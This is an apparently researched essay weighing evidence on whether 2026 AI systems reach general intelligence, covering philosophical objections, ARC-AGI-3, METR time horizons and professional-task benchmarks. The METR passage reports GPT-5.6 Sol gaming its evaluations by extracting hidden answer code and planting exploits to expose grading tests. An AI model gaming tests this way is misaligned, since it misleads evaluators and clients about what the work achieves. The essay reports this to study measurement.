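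Another reader asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could persuade him by itself, and he said no. The fruit example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Knowing how something was made can weaken the evidence from its behaviour, but showing that the behaviour is no evidence at all would take a separate argument.

### Are people and models two equal black boxes?

Vannacci (2026) tries to supply that argument in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He says Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. But engineers designed the models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He thinks this mechanism already explains what models do without adding intelligence, whereas no such alternative explanation is available for humans.

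A possible reply draws on Leon Bergen's remark to Johnson that engineers have built very capable systems, but "we do not understand why we were successful". Knowing that a model predicts the next word is a bit like knowing that a chess player is trying to win. It tells us what the training rewarded, but not how the model predicts the last line of a proof that nobody has written before.

Vannacci's standard is also too strict. He says AGI is possible in principle, but that establishing it would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. Every computer program does exactly what its mechanism makes it do, so even an undoubted AGI would fail his test if engineers understood it completely. Similarly, if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, it would be odd to conclude that people had never been intelligent.

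Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the more modest claim that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists in the 1960s trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. Few would credit them with flexible reasoning for this. In a more recent experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but used different criteria. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer.

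The news experiment is good evidence that the models of the time judged differently from people. Because this evidence also comes from observing behaviour, it supports Chen and colleagues' method, but it counts against their conclusion, at least for the models tested.

### Goals, bodies and learning

People also set their own goals, have bodies and learn from fairly little data. Critics think at least one of these is necessary for general intelligence, but Chen and colleagues think all three are features that humans merely happen to have.

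They concede that current models rarely start anything unprompted, but argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, comparing the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. One contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, finds the comparison unfair because the Oracle supposedly had purposes of its own and chose to wait for questions. He also argues that in a truly new situation nobody has said what the task is, so a general intelligence must be able to work out what is worth doing. On his view, a model that can't do this is only a very versatile tool, and the general intelligence belongs to whoever uses it.

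Another contributor replies that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to earlier ones when they get stuck. He suspects that they lack larger goals partly because companies don't want products with unpredictable intentions. Researchers have experimented with agents that generate their own goals.

Many intelligent people spend their working lives on goals that someone else chose, and show their intelligence in how they pursue them. Models can do some of this. When Mollick asked for a paper, for example, Fable 5.2 chose the research question. So the objection doesn't show that models lack intelligence, though it does show that they may fail definitions of AGI that require autonomy, such as the one in OpenAI's charter.

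Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body. They point to Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and add that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio. Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, replies that Hawking did have a body, and that critics mostly care about the constant feedback from the world that a body provides. Daniel Story notices an inconsistency in the argument. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then say that including tasks that involve movement is human-centred. They could avoid this by stating that they mean non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do.

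A deeper version of the objection is that text leaves things out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a thought experiment in which an octopus learns to imitate human messages. It can keep up a plausible social exchange, but it fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it cannot observe. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives a real example on his blog. Judges sometimes decide cases for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions. A model that learns from the opinions misses those reasons and so, he says, decides cases more like a law student than a judge.

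One of his readers asked whether this is a lack of intelligence or only ignorance. That seems the right question, because a brilliant person who had read only the published opinions would make the same mistake. The objection would be stronger if models still went wrong after being given the missing information. One contributor passed on a case of roughly this kind from the statistician Gary Smith. Models could draw a possum well, but when Smith asked for labels, they might put "ear" next to a foot. Another contributor attributed this to the way developers had attached image software to language models, and expected the problem to disappear within one to three years. That prediction is testable, unlike most claims about whether intelligence needs a body.

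One objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a standard plays as well as one who reached it in a year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi responds on Daily Nous that the gap between children and models is far too large for this comparison. She thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas a model relies on the sheer quantity of text.

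The chess reply works if the two masters really have the same skill, though not under Chollet's definition, which equates intelligence with the efficiency of learning. But suppose one master had memorised a million positions and the other understood the game. They might play equally well until someone changed the rules, as in Legg and Hutter's comparison of Deep Blue with Kasparov. The amount of training matters mainly because it suggests that a model may be like the first master.

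Models can also learn after training, which complicates the comparison with children. A model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, as with the equiantonyms. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered this especially important because it lets a model do things its designers never thought of.

### The main rival: coverage by training data

Chen and colleagues most need to rule out the explanation that a model is like the memorising chess master. On this account, it has read so much that nearly every question people think of asking resembles something in its training data, and it answers by recalling and blending what it has read. Chollet makes this objection to judging intelligence by skill, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, because developers can produce skill with enough training data.

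Success on an unfamiliar problem can be much stronger evidence of general intelligence than a pass on a famous exam. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with general intelligence would pass the exam with probability 0.95, and a model with only wide coverage would pass with probability 0.90. A pass then favours general intelligence by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, which is almost no evidence. If the probabilities of solving a problem unlike anything in the training data are 0.60 and 0.05, one success favours general intelligence by 12 to 1.

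The second step, that evidence accumulates, has a weakness. A hundred passes at 1.06 to 1 would multiply to odds of more than 200 to 1, but only if the exams were independent. They are not, because training data broad enough to cover one famous exam probably covers the others. After the first few passes, each new one adds very little evidence.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar concession in 2023. When a person passes a law exam, we assume she can also do many related things the exam didn't test. That assumption is much less safe for a model, because developers often tune models to the type of question on the test.

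Problems that nobody is known to have solved look like a better test, but it is hard to rule out that the training data contains an overlooked solution. A paper from early 2026, which a contributor quotes at Leiter Reports, lists four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős for which people had announced new AI-assisted solutions. Each time, someone later found the result already in the literature. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper settled another Erdős problem, apparently without its authors noticing. These cases don't prove that the models copied anything.

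The two explanations make different predictions in at least four situations:

| Observation | If the model has general ability | If it relies on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of task that someone invented after training ended | Some loss of performance, then improvement from a few examples | A steep drop |
| A familiar problem with one detail changed, so that the answer changes | It follows the change | It often gives the familiar answer |
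| A familiar problem with essential information missing | It asks for the information or admits it cannot answer | It often gives the "correct" answer anyway |
| A look at the model's internal workings | Procedures that work on new inputs | Mostly stored patterns for particular cases |

Evidence of the first kind comes from tests with deliberately unfamiliar puzzles. For the second and third kinds, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical research from 2025 in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the questions. Coverage would produce this pattern, which is hard to explain as medical reasoning. The models were older than those now in use, so the experiments would need to be repeated before the result could be applied to Astra or Fable.

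The fourth kind of evidence points the other way. Researchers who study the insides of language models have found induction heads, small circuits that detect a repeating pattern in the current text and continue it, even if the pattern is new. A contributor to Leiter Reports thinks it would be very strained to explain these as blending of the training data. Induction heads show that models contain some general procedures, but not how much of a model's expert work depends on them.

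Critics often express the coverage explanation by saying that models interpolate between known points rather than extrapolate beyond them. One contributor wrote that a model could produce a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, because it has examples of both, but could never have come up with "Eleanor Rigby". He also saw no reason to expect original proofs. If the Riemann proof stands and Claude supplied much of it, events proved him wrong about proofs within a year. The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is also hard to apply. A model represents text with so many variables that almost any new input falls outside the range of its training examples in some respect, so by a strict mathematical definition nearly everything it does is extrapolation.

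Models may well show real generalisation in some areas and little more than coverage in others. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and concludes that models have it in one sense and lack it in another.

For some purposes it hardly matters which explanation is right. Another of Leiter's readers believes that models only interpolate, but that most of what people do, including in science, is interpolation too. If so, a model with wide enough coverage could do most paid work and come close to AGI by an economic definition, even if it could not handle anything really new.

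## Scores on tests of general ability

A model's training data may have covered any one exam, so test designers have tried two ways to address this. One is to measure many separate abilities and look at the whole profile, as psychologists do with people. The other is to set tasks nobody has seen before and measure how quickly the model learns them.

### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took the first approach in October 2025. They adapted psychologists' tests for each of the ten domains in their definition of AGI. The table gives each domain's score out of 10.

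| Domain | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
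| Storing long-term memories | Summarise the novel draft the user showed it yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

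These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a full set for a 2026 model. Part of the reason may be that the test is laborious, because people have to grade each task by hand. Different graders can also reach different totals.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless the software around it keeps notes. Developers often work around this by putting everything relevant, such as a company's entire code, into the text the model processes before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

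Both models also scored zero for avoiding invented facts, which is part of the retrieval domain. One question asks what key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

GPT-5 lost one of its reasoning points on a card-sorting test, in which the player has to work out the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong" after each card.

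### What an average hides

The totals are ordinary averages, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 90%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is zero. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and low scores reduce it even more.

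| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 30% | 93% | 89% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The arithmetic mean suits the idea that generality is the number of different things a system can do. Nine perfect abilities out of ten are worth a great deal if a person can make up for the missing one, for example by keeping track of what the system forgets. The geometric mean is better if the abilities depend on one another and the system has to work alone, since failing at one can then ruin the rest. But the geometric mean is oddly sensitive to small improvements near zero. If nine abilities are perfect, raising the tenth from 0% to 1% raises the geometric mean from 0% to 63%.

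Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for penalising uneven profiles. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and when *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

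The exact figures depend on how he treats zeros. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, which makes its true geometric mean zero, but he reports 16% because he replaces the zero with a millionth. Using a billionth instead would have given about 8%.

The choice of mean doesn't affect whether a system counts as an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires 100%, because a system with full marks everywhere scores 100% whichever mean is used. It does affect statements like "GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile of scores alongside the total.

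### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, took the second approach. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win.

The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects, and they are designed not to resemble existing video games. They assume only very basic knowledge, such as that hidden objects still exist. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. Most take people a few minutes.

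Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps another 110 hidden, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and were designed to differ from them.

The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. If people typically need 10 actions for a level and the model needs 20, its efficiency is one half, which ARC Prize squares to give a score of 25% for the level. With 100 actions, the model would get 1%. A model that needs fewer actions than people typically do can score up to 115% on a level, but the score for each game is capped at 100%.

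Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth, which earns it a quarter of the credit for that level, and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) ÷ 15, or about 47%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any commercial model, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, and The Decoder reports that it solved five games no model had solved before. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% with different software around it.

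ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people even when they won, but Astra did not. In the better of the two set-ups and at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported a similar result for another agent, which cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and typically needed 77% as many actions as people on those levels. The paper attributes failures mainly to perception rather than planning, which is plausible because people see a coloured picture and models usually receive the grid as text.

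Astra was far less cost-efficient than a person. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can use any amount of computation before each move without penalty. That fits Chollet's definition of efficiency as learning from little experience, but an employer would also consider the cost.

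### One model, two scores

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record of the game gets too long, it condenses the earlier material (compaction) so that the model can continue.

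OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

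Astra's scores at lower reasoning settings depended heavily on the harness. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. With a little reasoning, its score in the Standard harness was even lower, at 17.5%. Perhaps a model that cannot reason in private writes more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

A harness can contain its designers' intelligence, which is one argument for treating 62.7% as Astra's real score. ARC Prize put as much human know-how as it could into a harness, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. In an earlier experiment, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at zero on another. The argument doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which has general features for managing memory and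 no strategies for the games.

A better argument is that the earlier scores of 7.8% and 30.16% came from the Standard harness, so they should be compared with 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That isn't unreasonable, since a person who knew she would soon forget her thoughts could write herself careful notes. Astra did write some notes, using its own compact code for object positions and planned moves.

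The human testers, however, could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and gives them that access in its own products. TNW objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But TNW also says that any developer can switch on the features that system used, so OpenAI sells its parts too.

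For the question of whether AGI exists, 99.9% seems the more relevant figure. Todd argued that nobody has an AGI if nobody has built the software it needs. In this case, OpenAI has built it. The lower figure is right for comparing Astra with other models, though that comparison may partly measure how well each model works with a poor memory. The software company Strands Agents says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and probably concerns the easier public games. But if it is roughly right, Opus 5 in July was much closer to Astra than the official scores suggest.

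### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Bigio and Sanders estimated from its published records that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because some people may solve games that the average tester does not.

About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize included a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So "100%" means that at least two people solved each game, not that anyone solved them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and its figures add up to 145 complete solutions, or 42% of attempts. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The 48% is a different measure, which gives credit for partly finished games and deducts credit for wasted moves.

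The human baseline also leaves out people who got stuck, because for each level it is the median number of actions among those who finished. A forum commenter, momom2, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a method that was bound to give an impressive result. This seems a fair criticism of the slogan. But choosing games that some people can solve doesn't by itself make models fail at them, and the models' failures in March were real, even if the harness caused some of them.

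The 48% may also understate people's ability. Testers had about 20 minutes for each game and received only $5 extra for solving it. The median failed attempt lasted just under six minutes, so many people probably gave up on games they could have solved.

Astra's 62.7% came from the hidden games, which are harder, so an average tester would presumably score less than 48% on them. If so, Astra beat the average person even in the Standard harness. This matters for definitions like Legg's, which compare a machine with ordinary people. ARC Prize's 100% is a higher standard, because it requires finishing every level about as efficiently as the people who finished it.

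### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and a step change, but did not claim that Astra is AGI. One reason is that it had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its other reason is that the games are narrow. They all have a similar format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal, while the real world is much more complicated and open-ended. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

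A critic could accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts. In its report on human testers, the foundation declared that "we do not yet have AGI" and cited the gap between people and models as proof. That gap has now closed on this test.

The accusation isn't quite fair. A system that can't learn a simple game that ordinary people can learn in minutes is probably not an AGI, but a system that can learn it may still be unable to do many other things. Chollet himself said in the spring only that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard there has been real progress, and anyone who argues that Astra is not an AGI now needs other evidence.

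### Contamination, faulty items and closed worlds

Testers call it contamination when a developer has trained a model on the test or on something very similar. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from the foundation's two earlier tests, which used grids of coloured squares, each colour represented by a number. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned the test or given the colour code. Its training data therefore almost certainly included such puzzles.

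Keeping the questions secret only partly prevents developers from training for a test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions, perhaps millions of times. The hidden questions then resemble ones the model has trained on, even though nobody leaked them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

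ARC-AGI-3 is better protected because the hidden games differ so much from the public ones. A developer could still train a model on many similar games, and in its account of Astra's result, ARC Prize does not discuss whether OpenAI did so. Even so, success on the hidden games is strong evidence against the coverage explanation. To check for contamination, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or replacing them with similar ones and seeing whether the score falls.

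Test items can also be faulty. ARC Prize found at least one level in which an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest moves. The human baseline at the time was the second-best player, so such luck could affect everyone's score. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the maximum score for a single level from 100% to 115%, which together increased scores by only about half a percentage point. The changes came after people had submitted nearly a million sets of results on the public games. Few tests get that much use, so similar faults elsewhere could easily go unnoticed.

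Published scores may not be final. TNW, citing an investigation by *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI changed five of the figures in its Astra announcement after publishing it. The reported rate at which Astra invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers call it "benchmaxxing" when companies rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. But Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI says scores routinely change just before a launch because the model version, the harness and the grading are all still changing. He would like companies to say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

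Even a perfectly designed game has a small set of moves, a guaranteed solution, and immediate feedback when a level is complete. Someone asked to find out why a charity is losing donors has none of these advantages. There may be no single cause, useful information may be missing, and it could take a year to learn whether the answer was right. The games are also short. Human testers had at most half an hour for each one, so even a score of 99.9% is little evidence that a system can remember what it learned last week, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

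## Performance on real jobs and in research

Whether any system meets the definition of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's charter depends on how well it does paid work without supervision. To judge this, we need results from long tasks and whole assignments, and some idea of what changes in organisations that use AI heavily.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

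1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. The model attempts each task six times, inside a harness.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the model should succeed four times out of five.

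The curve is logistic, or S-shaped, and one can write it as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 64-hour tasks. An employer who wanted 99% reliability could give it only tasks of under ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

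A time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans when they succeed. METR's professionals are new to each task, as a newly hired freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.

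In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at under four minutes for GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12). Frontier models' horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. These estimates depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR revised its tasks and testing software. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take them.

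METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates in March. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The model's 80% horizon, which Ramez Naam puts at about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is probably the last value these tasks could measure properly. Its 50% horizon was apparently near or beyond the 16-hour limit.

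GPT-5.6 Sol then caused a different problem. In June, METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol dug out hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its early submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts such attempts:

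| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because METR has few tasks long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. If Sol gets credit for cheating, its success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer, and the curve reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row runs to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

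METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest, 11.3 hours, is the most relevant to the charter's definition, because a client who pays for working software doesn't get it if the program merely fools the tests. But that figure may underestimate what Sol could do without cheating, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

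In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evaluations (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

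This is a serious limitation of the older time horizons. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, so models are likely to improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure.

### Assignments that somebody would pay for

According to OpenAI's launch figures, as listed by Business Standard, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for Sol.

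Astra's launch score of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam may include partial credit, so it may not be the share of professional tasks the model can finish. The exam has a measure that gives partial credit, and OpenAI used it in November to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with other models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. On that measure, a model that finishes 59 of 100 assignments and makes no progress on the rest gets the same score as one that does 59% of every assignment, though an employer would still need someone to complete all 100 of the second model's assignments. Business Standard's list doesn't separate full from partial completion for any of the three tests.

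Other tests give credit only for work that is complete or dependable. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. On the main measure of a legal test, any material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score for the whole assignment to zero. OpenAI says Astra passed this test at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2.

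The Remote Labor Index is closer to the charter's question because it compares the AI's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. In total, the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

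When the index came out, the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. To get the best work from each model, the testers gave it up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise its work before delivery. These results don't include Astra or Fable 5.2, so today's best score may well be higher.

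Some of the failures would be obvious to a client. One project required a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and Fable 5's ring looked good from a distance but had crude prongs. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

That picture also helps explain why the Center for AI Safety still pays people to grade. It built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to catch the fake, and current agents are weak at operating that kind of software.

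GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, has the same difficulty. Its automated grader agrees with industry experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. OpenAI has since made an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2. That gain doesn't measure how either model compares with a human professional.

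Even recent models score low on a newer test, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November. It has long tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. Only Carbon scored above zero in finance, where an agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files.

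GDPx probably understates what the models can do. SemiAnalysis says safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and that Astra would come first if the three fields where the filters intervened were excluded. The tasks come from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have a commercial interest in showing that models still need more of it. Tamindir gives no human score for comparison, and some professionals might also fail these tasks within the eight-hour limit.

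In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) looked at the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a similar test. They concluded that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance designer, for example, also has to find clients, work out what they really want and deal with them when they change their minds.

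Low scores are more informative, because a system that cannot produce acceptable work from a clear brief is unlikely to do better with a vague one. On this evidence, no public system in late 2026 outperforms humans at most paid work, even excluding physical work.

METR's time horizons also don't show which jobs models can do. On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rate does not fall as projects get longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

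### AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

If AI systems could do most paid work by themselves, AI companies should be among the first to use them that way, because they have the newest models, staff who know how to use them, and strong reasons to try.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

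The word "can" covers a lot of failures. By the estimates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, agents working alone succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time, up from 13%. The rates vary widely by type of work. The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure in this table come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*:

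| Kind of work at OpenAI | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) highlights the report's caveat that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. If they have learned to do the tasks the agents can't handle themselves, the success rate would rise even with the same model. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the improvement, because people tend to give a better assistant harder work.

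Researchers also told OpenAI where the core ideas for its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, those who worked on pretraining, the main stage of training, said all the core ideas came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce slop that someone has to check closely. Still, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model.

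Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

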